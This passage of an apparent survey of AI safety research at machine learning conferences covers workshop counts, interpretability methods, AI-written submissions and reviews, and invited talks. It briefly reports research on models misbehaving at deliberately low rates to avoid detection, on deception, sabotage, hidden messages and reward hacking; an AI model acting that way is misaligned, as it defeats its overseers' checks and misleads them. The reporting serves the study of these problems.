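Over a million uses, the agent would still misbehave about 100 times. The paper shows that models can act at such low rates when asked to, but not that any model does so to escape detection.

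### More proposals than rooms

Safety workshops multiplied along with workshops in general. The figures below come from the conferences' announcements, including *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) and announcements by Sui and colleagues for ICLR 2024 and 2025 and by Neu and Paquette for ICML. Acceptance rates are based on the number of valid proposals where the conference gives it.

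| Conference | Proposals | Workshops accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | not published | 63 (San Diego 55, Mexico City 8) | – |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 477 (454 valid) | 102 (Sydney 48, Paris 28, Atlanta 26) | 22% |
| ICML 2025 | about 150 | not given | – |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
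| ICLR 2026 | 151 (135 valid) | 40 | 30% |

Proposals to NeurIPS more than doubled in two years. ICLR doubled its number of workshops in 2025 by adding a second workshop day, then held 40 again the next year despite receiving about a quarter more proposals. NeurIPS could accept 102 workshops because it had three venues. The table also omits related meetings such as EurIPS, a European meeting affiliated with NeurIPS, which chose 18 workshops from 52 proposals in 2025, according to *PPML@EurIPS* (2025).

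These are substantial events. The organizers of the 40 ICLR workshops in 2025 expected 3,685 paper submissions between them, or about 92 each.

### Did safety outgrow the conference?

One way to count safety workshops at NeurIPS is to classify the workshops by title. A narrow definition covers workshops whose title or subtitle refers to safety, security, alignment with people, red teaming, adversarial attacks or trust. A broad definition adds interpretability, the evaluation of AI systems, privacy, fairness, regulation and responsible development.

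| NeurIPS | All workshops | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 56 | 7 (12.5%) | 14 (25.0%) |
| 2025 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 10 (15.9%) |
| 2026 | 102 | 11 (10.8%) | 22 (21.6%) |

The seven narrow titles of 2024 are the workshops on red teaming, pluralistic alignment, safe generative AI, adversarial machine learning and trustworthy agents, plus two on medicine that mention security or trust. The eleven of 2026 are on:

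- agents in the wild;
- language-model security;
- child safety;
- alignment between people and AI systems that influence each other;
- personalized, aligned memory;
- secure quantum machine learning;
- trustworthy evaluation;
- trustworthy AI for good;
- whether to trust language models as judges;
- trust in health agents;
- trust in science through interpretable models.

Between 2024 and 2026, the number of safety workshops grew by 57 per cent under both the narrow and broad definitions, while the total number of workshops grew by 82 per cent. Safety workshops would have kept their 2024 share if there had been 13 in 2026 under the narrow definition, instead of 11, and about 26 under the broad definition, instead of 22.

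Such small gaps depend on how workshops are classified. SoLaR counts only as broad because its title doesn't mention safety, although its papers did. Six more titles from 2026 concern reliability, robustness, verification or AI's failures. Adding them would raise that year's broad share to 27.5 per cent and leave 2024's unchanged. SoLaR's departure alone accounts for part of the dip in 2025, so a single year's change is weak evidence of a trend. The same definitions cover 16 and 26 per cent of the 43 titles that Neu and Paquette list for ICML 2026.

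The number of accepted workshops also doesn't measure interest in organizing them. Salim and colleagues say they turned down strong proposals on language models in 2024 to leave room for other subjects. Chairs who balance topics this way will tend to keep any popular topic's share of workshops roughly steady.

Workshops on agents, by contrast, clearly grew faster than the conference. Two titles mentioned agents in 2024 and 23 did in 2026, a rise from 4 to 23 per cent of all titles. Only six of those 23 count as safety workshops, even on the broad definition. Most of the others are about making agents more useful, in fields from operating systems to biology.

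### Wider concern or wider vocabulary?

Safety's steady share of a much larger conference could mean that concern about safety has spread through the field, or that more kinds of work are now called safety while work on catastrophic risk has stayed small.

Some evidence suggests that interest in safety has spread to workshops that neither definition would count. At ICLR 2026, the organizers of a workshop on finance wanted agents to be "safe, trustworthy, and socially aligned". A workshop on world models, which predict how an environment will change, added sessions on failures, with an emphasis on safety and robustness. Its first edition had drawn over 1,500 people, far more than any Alignment Workshop. Fairness researchers held a workshop on alignment methods and agents. Most of these organizers became known for work outside the safety community. But it is easy to mention safety in a proposal,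 and NeurIPS, for one, asks reviewers to consider a workshop's broader impacts.

The vocabulary has widened. Five of the eleven narrow titles of 2026 qualify only because they mention trust, compared with one of seven in 2024. Without them there are six in each year, and the share falls from 10.7 per cent in 2024 to 5.9 per cent in 2026. The word "alignment" is also an unreliable guide to whether work is about AI safety. Organizers of an ICLR workshop on representational alignment, which compares how brains and neural networks encode information, counted 688 ICLR submissions on that subject in 2026, up from 303 two years earlier. Hardly any of these would be about controlling AI.

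None of the 102 titles for NeurIPS 2026 mentions catastrophic or existential risk. One, *AI & Science: Evolution or Extinction?*, contains the word "extinction" but seems to be about the future of science. NeurIPS's description of a 2025 workshop in Mexico City on responsible and trustworthy models lists harms ranging from bias and misinformation to environmental damage, but doesn't mention losing control of AI.

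ICLR 2026 had a workshop on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. Nick Bostrom and others writing about existential risk had long feared this as a route to superintelligence. The organizers treated it mainly as an engineering goal, asking how to build such systems and make them reliable, but they also included governance among the topics.

Paper titles give a more favourable picture than workshop titles. Of the 144 papers at ICLR's 2026 workshop on trustworthy AI, 13 (9 per cent) have titles about deception, sabotage, hidden abilities or messages, reward hacking, or the oversight of models that might misbehave. The share at SoLaR in 2024 was 7 per cent. Krakovna classed 14 per cent of the papers at ICLR's 2019 *Safe Machine Learning* workshop as long-term, though her category was broader and she knew the papers themselves. Counting by title also misses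 some relevant work, such as the paper on acting at low probabilities.

Judging by titles, then, the second reading is closer to the truth about shares. Research on the dangers that most worry the safety community is still roughly a tenth of what even a sympathetic workshop accepts. The number of such papers has grown, from five at the 2019 workshop to at least 13 at the 2026 one, and the later authors could test their ideas on models that people use. Many of them also no longer needed a workshop of their own, because a reviewer who cares only about reliable products has good reason to accept a paper on catching an agent that cheats.

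## Interpretability workshops, 2016–2026

The first *Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* workshop and the first *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* workshop both took place at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. Percy Liang helped organize the reliability workshop and gave an invited talk at the interpretability one, according to the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016). The interpretability workshop had few other visible ties to the safety community. Its organizers were Been Kim of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM. They wanted to bring together researchers who build models simple enough to understand and researchers who explain black boxes, models whose workings are hard to follow.

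The series reached its fifth edition in 2020 with the *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, listed by Adrian Weller, Xiang and colleagues. Its announcement, like the one in 2016, called it "a very exciting time to study interpretable machine learning". Weller had also proposed the 2015 symposium *Algorithms Among Us* with two others.

### Explanations that people can use

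A medical project shows why researchers wanted such explanations. Rich Caruana, another speaker in New York, and his colleagues had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but they decided it was too dangerous to use. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a simpler model trained on the same records had learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying.

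The rule matched the records because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that kept those patients alive. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it. Testing on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those records would have contained the pattern too.

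In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, presented at the workshop, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that using only models people can read, such as short lists of rules, gives up too much accuracy and flexibility. They also noted that people differ in what they can read, citing one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently went through 29,050. They preferred to keep the black-box model and explain its answers one at a time, using LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations).

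LIME first divides an input into pieces that people understand, such as the words of a sentence or patches of a photograph. It removes some pieces at random, runs the model on the altered version, and repeats this thousands of times. Then it looks for a simple formula *g* that imitates the model *f* on these versions by minimizing

Σ *π*(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]²

Here *z* is an altered version, and the weight *π*(*z*) is larger the closer *z* is to the original. The formula may use only a few pieces, so that a person can understand it.

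Suppose a model scores how positive a sentence is, from 0 to 1:

| Version | Model's score |
|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.9 |
| This is bad | 0.1 |
| This is not | 0.4 |

A formula that starts at −0.4, adds 0.8 if "not" is present and adds 0.5 if "bad" is present fits all three versions exactly. Both words count as positive because removing either one lowers the score. Ribeiro and colleagues got this pattern from a real neural network. The formula is fair for this sentence but would be badly wrong for most others containing "bad". With both words removed, it gives −0.4, which isn't a possible score. LIME allows such errors because it gives little weight to versions far from the original sentence.

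In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether these explanations help people. They trained a classifier to distinguish messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94 per cent of the test messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

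On a separate collection of religious and atheist texts, the classifier was only 57.3 per cent accurate. A second version, without many of the misleading words, scored lower on the original test (88.6 per cent) but higher on the new texts (69.0 per cent). Anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier, but people recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, usually picked the better one after seeing explanations for a handful of messages.

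In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who suspected it was using the snow rose from 12 to 25.

These tests favoured LIME because both faults showed up as a word or patch that anyone could recognize as irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's method of graying out patches could not explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole image. They also warn that explanations of different predictions may contradict one another.

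### Is interpretability necessary?

At the same 2016 workshop, Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questioned whether researchers knew what they were studying. Lipton distinguished transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from explanations made afterwards, which may be useful without describing the mechanism. He also denied that simple kinds of model are automatically transparent. A very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network, and the weights in a linear model can mislead. For instance, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

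Lipton also noticed that the various demands for interpretability arise when the score a model is trained to maximize differs from what people care about. An employer can measure a hiring program's accuracy, but it is much harder to write ethics and legality into a formula. This is close to the problem of misspecified objectives that the alignment workshops discussed, although Lipton was writing about ordinary prediction, not agents.

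His complaint was widely shared. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) found little agreement on what interpretability is or how to measure it. Researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application or assumed that a type of model was interpretable and tried to make it more accurate.

NIPS held a symposium on interpretable machine learning in Long Beach on 7 December 2017, two days before *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* at the same conference. More than 3,000 people reportedly attended. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017) lists 25 papers, on subjects including stress in plants, drilled holes and Amazon's catalogue. According to NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the organizers said that interpretability could help fields including safe AI, and that makers of self-driving cars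 need to understand their systems' rare but serious mistakes.

The main event was a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability at all. Yann LeCun argued that it doesn't, because thorough testing is what matters, and pointed out that people took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana replied with the pneumonia case, in which the researchers discovered the fault only because one of the models was readable. LeCun conceded that testers have to be careful.

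A few days later, *In Code We Trust?* (Bau, 2017) gave a more general argument against relying on tests. David Bau, then a doctoral student, noted that an input of only 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no test can cover a significant share of them. He added that a sample can stand in for the rest only if the world stays the same, and that opponents will try to change it. He concluded that people should be able to understand rules that govern a system's behaviour, and chose this as his dissertation topic.

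Bau's argument is sound within its limits, but it also counts against LIME, which explains a model by running it on a sample of inputs. An explanation can apply beyond the inputs tested only if it describes something that stays fixed when the input changes, most obviously the network itself.

In his symposium paper *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton objected that researchers had proposed solutions before posing the questions, and that some offered an attractive picture as proof that a model was interpretable. The organizers of a NeurIPS workshop that week, *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017), likewise wrote that the methods' practical usefulness "still needs to be demonstrated".

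### Taking the network apart

A doctor using LIME can learn which symptoms pushed a prediction towards flu. A researcher in mechanistic interpretability tries to find the computation inside the network that turned those symptoms into the prediction. The researcher can test a proposed explanation by altering the part of the network it involves and checking whether the output changes as expected.

One obstacle is that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks store more features (recognizable properties of the input) than they have neurons, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and three features:

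| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | −0.87 |

All three features affect the first neuron, so its value alone doesn't identify any of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to recover the features from both neurons together. It rewrites the activation *x* as a sum of feature directions *d*ᵢ, each with a strength *h*ᵢ of zero or more, and learns to minimize

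‖*x* − Σ *h*ᵢ *d*ᵢ‖² + *λ* Σ *h*ᵢ

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes using many features, and *λ* sets how heavily.

If the network reads a French text and the French feature has a strength of 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). The autoencoder could rebuild this from French alone at strength 2, or from code at 1, French at 3 and legal language at 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The total strength is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is simpler and correct.

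A text with all three features in equal amounts would give an activation of (0, 0), and no method could recover the features from it. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time. Real language models have thousands of neurons in a layer, and the autoencoder has to learn the directions from many activations. It doesn't label the directions, so someone has to read the texts that activate each feature and work out what they share. This takes judgement, and people can still fool themselves with an attractive example.

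This research may also explain some older problems, such as adversarial attacks. In the table, more French lowers the reading for code because the two directions aren't at right angles. A paper at the NeurIPS 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, described in *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), argued that adversarial attacks exploit this kind of interference, and that it explains why attacks on one model also work on another.

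### Why the field grew up outside academia

Researchers at OpenAI and later Anthropic did much of the early mechanistic work and published it as long, illustrated web articles. One of them was Chris Olah, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Company researchers depend less than academics on conference papers to keep their jobs, and an article with dozens of interactive diagrams is hard to turn into an eight-page anonymous submission. Many readers were in the safety community and already followed such work online.

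Newcomers could also start without a supervisor. The organizers of the first academic workshop on the subject credited free tutorials, introductory guides and easy-to-use software with much of the field's rapid growth.

Meanwhile, academic researchers in natural language processing had held BlackboxNLP, a workshop on looking inside neural networks, since 2018. According to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), by 2024 there were "relatively separate threads of work in industry and academia", each with slightly different terms and notation. A researcher in one thread could easily miss or repeat a result from the other.

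### From Vienna to Seoul

That workshop took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Its organizers, who came from Google DeepMind, a small research group and several universities, aimed to bring these lines of research together. Bau, by then a professor, gave the opening talk, and Olah gave the last one remotely. The organizers accepted 93 of 143 submissions (65 per cent).

In their call for papers, they mentioned the criticism that researchers had used cherry-picked toy tasks, and asked for cases where mechanistic interpretability beats simpler methods, such as retraining the model, in a "fair fight". They also invited rigorous negative results. Judging by the titles, three of the five papers they honoured examined the field's own methods. One measured progress on sparse autoencoders and similar techniques using models trained on board games, where researchers know what a model should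 track, such as which piece is on which square.

Researchers from the two traditions met again that December at the NeurIPS workshop *Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future*. Its organizers invited Neel Nanda, who had helped organize the Vienna workshop, to talk about sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) promised to assess how well they had worked over the past year and identify their biggest problems. Mechanistic researchers now faced the question Lipton had put to the rest of the field in 2016, whether an interpretation that looks convincing is useful.

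The second mechanistic interpretability workshop, at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego, drew over 600 people. For the third, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, the organizers built the programme around a dispute between what Lee and Arcuschin Moreno called "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". Roughly, the ambitious researchers hope to reverse-engineer networks thoroughly, and the pragmatic ones would settle for methods that help with a particular problem. The dispute matters for safety because a partial method may catch some kinds of misbehaviour years before anyone can explain a whole model, but may also miss the kinds that nobody thought to look for.

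By then researchers could hand much of the work to AI. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk for FAR.AI, Chenhao Tan (2025) called the field "a dream problem for research agents" because every experiment runs on a computer and an agent can test its conclusions by intervening on the model. He thought the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing them. His system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its results replicate, and whether they extend to new cases. The Seoul workshop's chairs soon faced a similar reviewing bottleneck.

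### AI-written papers and reviews

*An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by the workshop's programme chairs, examines the submissions to all three editions. Although the chairs were experts in the subject, they had sometimes read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed.

| Edition | Submissions | With a single author | From someone who was first author on several |
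|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 | 9% | 6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | – | – |
| ICML 2026 | 801 | 24% | 19% |

One person was first author on six papers in 2026. Solo papers account for about 27 per cent of the growth since 2024, but papers with two or more authors also increased, from about 130 to about 610. Arditi and colleagues don't try to separate the effect of AI tools from the field's ordinary growth.

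The rules may also have contributed. The 2024 organizers had turned away papers already accepted by a conference. In 2026 they welcomed papers from the ICML main conference and papers under review at NeurIPS, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). The deadline was 8 May, two days after the NeurIPS deadline, so authors could submit the paper they had just finished for NeurIPS with little extra work.

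Before reviews began, the chairs ran every submission's abstract through Pangram, the AI-text detector that NeurIPS used on its position papers, and checked its bibliography for invented references. One of the chairs looked at each flagged paper, and they rejected it only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the fabrication was egregious. They rejected 59 papers, about 7 per cent of submissions.

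ICML gave the workshop space for roughly 200 posters in the hall, enough for a quarter of the submissions. The overall acceptance rate was higher, because the chairs also accepted papers as virtual posters so as not to reject good work for lack of space. The 65 per cent figure for Vienna covers every accepted paper, so comparing it with the quarter would exaggerate how much more selective the workshop had become.

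Arditi and colleagues divided each paper into passages, scored each one with Pangram, and calculated the share that scored above 0.75. They followed the NeurIPS method closely, so their figures probably also depend heavily on passage length. Pangram scores only writing style, so a paper written by hand would get a low score even if an agent ran all the experiments, and a paper written by a model would get a high one even if a researcher did all the research alone. Pangram's chief executive provided free use of the detector, but the chairs carried out the analysis.

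AI-written text became more common with each edition. Over 90 per cent of the spotlight papers in the study had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged as AI-written. Rejected papers had more flagged text, and papers rejected without review had the most, partly because the chairs had used Pangram to find candidates for rejection. The pattern among reviewed papers is more informative, but it doesn't show that AI writing made the papers worse. Careless authors may use more of it, and reviewers who dislike the style may give those papers lower scores.

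Reviewers also used AI. In 2024, almost every review seemed to be written by a person. In 2026, Pangram flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17 per cent of reviews in full. Each section of a review is usually only one or two passages long, so a few generated sentences can greatly affect the result, but a rise from almost none to one in six in two years is too large to dismiss.

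Arditi and colleagues then compared AI-written and human reviews of AI-written papers, leaving out papers and reviews that Pangram couldn't classify confidently. Among heavily AI-written papers, the average recommendation was 3.82 in AI-written reviews and 3.08 in human ones. But the two kinds of review might have gone to papers of different quality, so the chairs also looked at 24 AI-written papers that had at least one review of each kind. On the same paper, recommendation scores were on average 1.38 points higher in the AI-written reviews, which were also more favourable on all four of the narrower ratings.

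The pairing rules out differences between papers as the explanation, but not differences between reviewers. People who leave a review to AI may be less expert, or more generous to everyone. Reviews of 24 AI-written papers also can't show whether AI-written reviews are more favorable to AI-written work in particular or to all papers. To find out, the chairs would need the same paired comparison for papers that people wrote. Either way, a weak paper has a better chance if its reviewers don't read it themselves, which gives people a reason to submit more weak papers.

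The chairs accept AI as a research tool and want authors to take responsibility for any work that carries their names. They suggest publishing all submissions, including rejected ones, with the authors' names after review, as ICLR already does. This would probably deter people with a reputation to protect. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that most authors in the field have such a reputation.

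A limit on submissions doesn't depend on reputation. According to another reply, the journal TMLR has adopted a yearly allowance for each researcher, after single-author papers had increased 13-fold in a year. A solo paper uses half of the author's allowance, and a paper with nine authors uses a ninth of each person's. Six solo papers would use three years' allowance, or a year and a half's for reviewers, who get double. The drawback is that people could add authors who did no work.

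### Should the workshop become a conference?

The Seoul workshop received almost nine times as many submissions as ICLR workshop organizers expected on average in 2025. Arditi and colleagues calculate that if submissions doubled twice more, the workshop would receive about 3,200, close to the number ICLR received in 2022, and would be operating on the scale of a small conference.

Independence would let the organizers book enough space for every good paper, spread the programme over several days, and plan ahead instead of competing for a place each time. Fairness researchers had already turned a workshop series into a conference.

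Yet a bigger hall wouldn't provide more reviewers. Under the NeurIPS guideline of three reviews per paper and at most three papers per reviewer, the organizers need as many reviewers as papers. They would have needed about 740 for the papers that reached review in Seoul, and would need 3,200 after two more doublings. A conference that formally published its papers would also give people a stronger reason to mass-produce them than a non-archival workshop does.

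A separate conference might not attract the best work either. Mechanistic interpretability papers now get into the main conferences, and their authors can also present them at the workshop because it is non-archival. If a new conference demanded exclusive rights, most of those authors would probably choose ICML or NeurIPS instead. A separate conference would also lose casual visitors. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno argued for the workshop by saying that anyone who has trained a neural network has probably wondered how it works. Most of those people would not travel to a separate conference to find out.

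These objections seem stronger than the case for leaving, at least until the organizers know how much of the growth would remain under a limit on submissions. A second day or a shared reviewer pool would be easier to try and to undo than leaving.

Organizers can also split interpretability among several workshops. None of the 102 workshops planned for NeurIPS 2026 has "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, but at least four are about interpretability, according to NeurIPS. Three are due to be held in Sydney, on rigorous foundations for understanding language models, interpreting the behaviour of agents, and using interpretable models in science. A fourth, in Atlanta, is on discovering new knowledge inside AI models. Smaller workshops are easier to review for, but researchers can't attend workshops in both cities on the same day, and the lines of research that the Vienna organizers wanted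 to bring together could separate again.

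## Keynotes, invited talks and tutorials, 2017–2026

Invited talks and tutorials help to show whether interest in alignment has spread beyond the safety community, because they are meant for everyone and the conference's own committees choose them. Many workshops run at once, and people mostly go to the ones on their own subject, so a researcher who works on image models can attend NeurIPS without entering a safety workshop.

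NeurIPS reports that for 2026 it first appointed a senior member to each of those committees, typically someone who had done a similar job at an earlier NeurIPS or another major conference. It then chose the other members with that person, and the board reviewed the choices. This favours people with long records in general machine learning, who have no special reason to prefer AI safety to any other subject.

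The table lists the safety-related talks and tutorials from six programmes: the ICML 2019 tutorials, the NeurIPS 2025 tutorials in Mexico City, and the invited talks at ICML 2025, NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026. ICLR 2026 has no entry.

| Date | Event | Speaker or title | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ICML tutorial | *Safe Machine Learning* | alignment and fairness |
| 2025 | ICML invited talk | Anca Dragan | alignment |
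| 2025 | ICML invited talk | Frauke Kreuter | alignment |
| 2 December 2025 | NeurIPS tutorial | *From Tuning to Guarantees* | robustness |
| 2 December 2025 | NeurIPS tutorial | *Science of Trustworthy Generative Foundation Models* | trust in general |
| 3 December 2025 | NeurIPS invited talk | Zeynep Tufekci | social harm |
| July 2026 | ICML invited talk | Verena Rieser | alignment |
| July 2026 | ICML invited talk | Arvind Narayanan | social harm |
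| July 2026 | ICML invited talk | Pascale Fung | ethics and social harm |

The last three rows go by the speakers' research, because ICML announced the people before it announced their topics.

### Safe Machine Learning, 2019

Alignment was part of the official tutorial programme by 2019 at the latest. Silvia Chiappa and Jan Leike gave the ICML tutorial *Safe Machine Learning* that June, a month after the ICLR workshop of nearly the same name. They used the workshop's three categories: specification, robustness and assurance. According to the abstract, specification problems arise from objectives that are only surrogates for the ones people wanted.

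The tutorial focused mostly on specification, and within that on fairness and the alignment of reinforcement learning agents. The organizers of the ICLR workshop had less freedom to choose their focus because they depended on submissions, whereas tutorial speakers can give half an afternoon to a subject that hardly anyone is working on yet.

The idea of a surrogate objective connects the two. Suppose a company trains a hiring program on its managers' past decisions. The managers hired 60 of 100 qualified men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. A program that predicts their decisions perfectly will reproduce the gap, and making it more accurate won't help, because the fault is in the decisions it is trained to predict. The boat in *CoastRunners* was also trained on a flawed objective, the game's score.

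A remedy for biased hiring records might not help with a reinforcement learning agent. The hiring program copies an error that is already in the records, and someone who finds the error can correct for it. The agent searches for whatever earns reward, so it can find gaps between the reward and the goal that nobody has seen before, and a more capable agent will tend to find more of them.

The tutorial's abstract starts from the spread of machine learning into real tasks, which no one at ICML would have disputed, so the audience didn't have to believe anything about superintelligence. The abstract does assume that there is a desired objective for the surrogate to fall short of. Somebody has to decide what that objective is, and in 2025 an invited speaker devoted her talk to this problem.

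### Three arguments from the main stage

Dragan had helped organize *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, an alignment workshop at NIPS, in 2017. By the time ICML invited her to address the whole conference in 2025, she was co-leading post-training for Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into a usable assistant. In that job she was applying ideas similar to the workshop's to a product.

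According to Conference Intel's *What to optimize for*, she argued that a system has to infer the reward people intended, which adds to the difficulty of writing down a reward function. Nobody can observe the intended reward directly, and the evidence for it is noisy because people are biased and not always rational.

A small example, which is not from the talk, shows what inference adds. A developer wants to know whether users prefer accurate answers or flattering ones, and starts out thinking both equally likely. Users who want accuracy still pick the flattering answer 40 per cent of the time, because they miss its mistakes. Users who want flattery pick it 90 per cent of the time. Out of ten ratings, four favour the flattering answer and six the accurate one. The probability of those ratings under each hypothesis is

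users want accuracy: 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.0012

users want flattery: 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.00000066

The first is about 1,800 times the second, so these users almost certainly want accuracy. A system that took every rating at face value would conclude that they want flattery four times in ten.

But this depends on the 40 per cent figure. If users who want accuracy missed the mistakes 90 per cent of the time, both kinds of user would give the same ratings, and a developer could not tell them apart however many ratings it collected. The developer therefore needs to know how people go wrong as well as what they choose. This probably gets harder as models improve, because their mistakes become more difficult to spot.

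In the talk summarized in Conference Intel's *Adaptive Alignment*, Kreuter, a social scientist, pointed out that machine learning researchers concentrate on how to make models behave as desired, and asked what exactly they are aligning the models with. Values, norms and preferences vary between people and change over time, so they are difficult to capture in data.

This could go wrong even with honest raters and a good training method. Suppose 70 per cent of younger people and 30 per cent of older people prefer blunt answers. If 80 per cent of the raters are young, 62 per cent of the ratings favour bluntness (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If only 40 per cent of the eventual users are young, 46 per cent of users prefer bluntness (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3). The model would learn a preference that most of its users don't share, and its developers would have no sign of a problem.

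Survey researchers would correct this error by giving the older raters' answers more weight. This works only if someone recorded the raters' ages and age is the difference that matters. Weighting also wouldn't show a developer that people have changed their minds since the survey. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues had asked how to combine people's views fairly, but any method they might recommend still depends on whose views were collected and when.

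Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton and a *New York Times* columnist, told the NeurIPS audience that December that concentrating on artificial general intelligence or superintelligence means overlooking nearer dangers. According to NeurIPS (2025), she argued that generative AI changes the world by making things that were already possible "cheap, easy, fast, and large-scale". Many institutions depend on those things being slow or expensive. A long, careful letter used to be some proof of the writer's effort, and a recording was some proof that an event took place. Existing AI can destroy such proof without being especially intelligent.

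The AI-written position papers of 2026 soon gave the conference its own example. A paper used to show that someone had spent weeks on a subject, and reviewers relied on this, perhaps more than they realized.

Tufekci's case for taking present harms seriously seems strong. It is a weaker argument against worrying about superintelligence, because "good-enough" AI can do damage first without reducing the later danger. The two concerns compete mainly for attention, including in invited talks.

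There is little record of how audiences received these talks and tutorials. Conference Intel calls Dragan's talk well structured and intellectually honest, but this praise appears under the heading "AI review", so it is not evidence of what the audience thought.

### How often alignment gets an invited talk

NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 had 18 invited speakers in total. One, Rieser of Google DeepMind, works mainly on alignment. She leads research on the responsible development of frontier models, including what ICML calls "sociotechnical alignment", which also considers the people and institutions around a model. Three speakers work largely on ethics or social harm. None was invited mainly to speak about security, although attacks and defences had been common topics at safety workshops for years.

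One in 18 sounds meagre, but there are very few places to go round. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that alignment makes up 5 per cent of the field and that organizers draw speakers at random. They would then pick 0.9 alignment researchers in 18, and a line-up of six would include none about 74 per cent of the time:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

Organizers try for variety, so they don't choose talks at random. Even so, the absence of alignment from a single line-up is almost no evidence that committees were avoiding the subject. It would take several years of absences to suggest that. The two alignment talks at ICML 2025 are somewhat stronger evidence of the organizers' views, because they would be unlikely if the organizers had thought the subject marginal. Alignment had reached the main stage by then, but line-ups from only two years can't show when it first did.

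The count also depends on which talks qualify as safety talks. Maja Matarić's abstract is about how what people want from machines differs from what they need and what they are getting (ICLR, 2026). This is recognizably an alignment question, but her background is 25 years of research on how people and robots interact, and her examples are children, patients and the elderly. Percy Liang, who had spoken about specifying an AI system's goals at the 2015 symposium, gave a keynote on Marin, a project to develop large models in public, in which anyone can propose, review or run experiments. Liang presented this as a better way to do science as companies disclose less and less. It would also let outsiders check how a powerful model was trained.

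At NeurIPS 2025, Melanie Mitchell spoke about systems that beat people on tests of humanlike thinking but fail at real tasks in ways no person would. She proposed borrowing methods from psychologists who study infants and animals. Those psychologists can't take a correct answer as proof of understanding, and safety evaluators have the same problem when a model passes their tests. At the same conference, Richard Sutton called for agents that learn continually and make plans. Such agents raise Shane Legg's old question of whether a system keeps its original goals as it changes, though NeurIPS's summary of the talk doesn't mention it.

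Feedbagel's *ICML 2026 Keynote* (2026) lists a talk on what work will be left for humans as AI advances. The speaker was presumably Narayanan or the economist Susan Athey, who both study how technology affects work. In 2015, Andrew Ng called unemployment the biggest challenge, so concern about jobs has been at least as lasting as concern about superintelligence.

### Two tutorials on models people can rely on

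Two of the six tutorials in Mexico City on 2 December 2025 were related to safety, according to NeurIPS (2025). The others covered more efficient networks, satellite data, agents that write code for graphics chips, and how models track word order.

*From Tuning to Guarantees* covered how to choose a system's settings, such as how readily a language model refuses a request. Developers usually try many settings and keep the one that tests best. Because the best of many results is partly luck, the speakers treated each setting as a hypothesis to test.

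Suppose a company will accept harmful answers to at most 5 per cent of risky prompts. It tries 20 settings on 50 prompts each, and unknown to the company every setting fails 10 per cent of the time. Any one of them has an 11 per cent chance of failing on two prompts or fewer, which would look acceptable. If the company uses fresh prompts for each setting, the chance that at least one looks acceptable is

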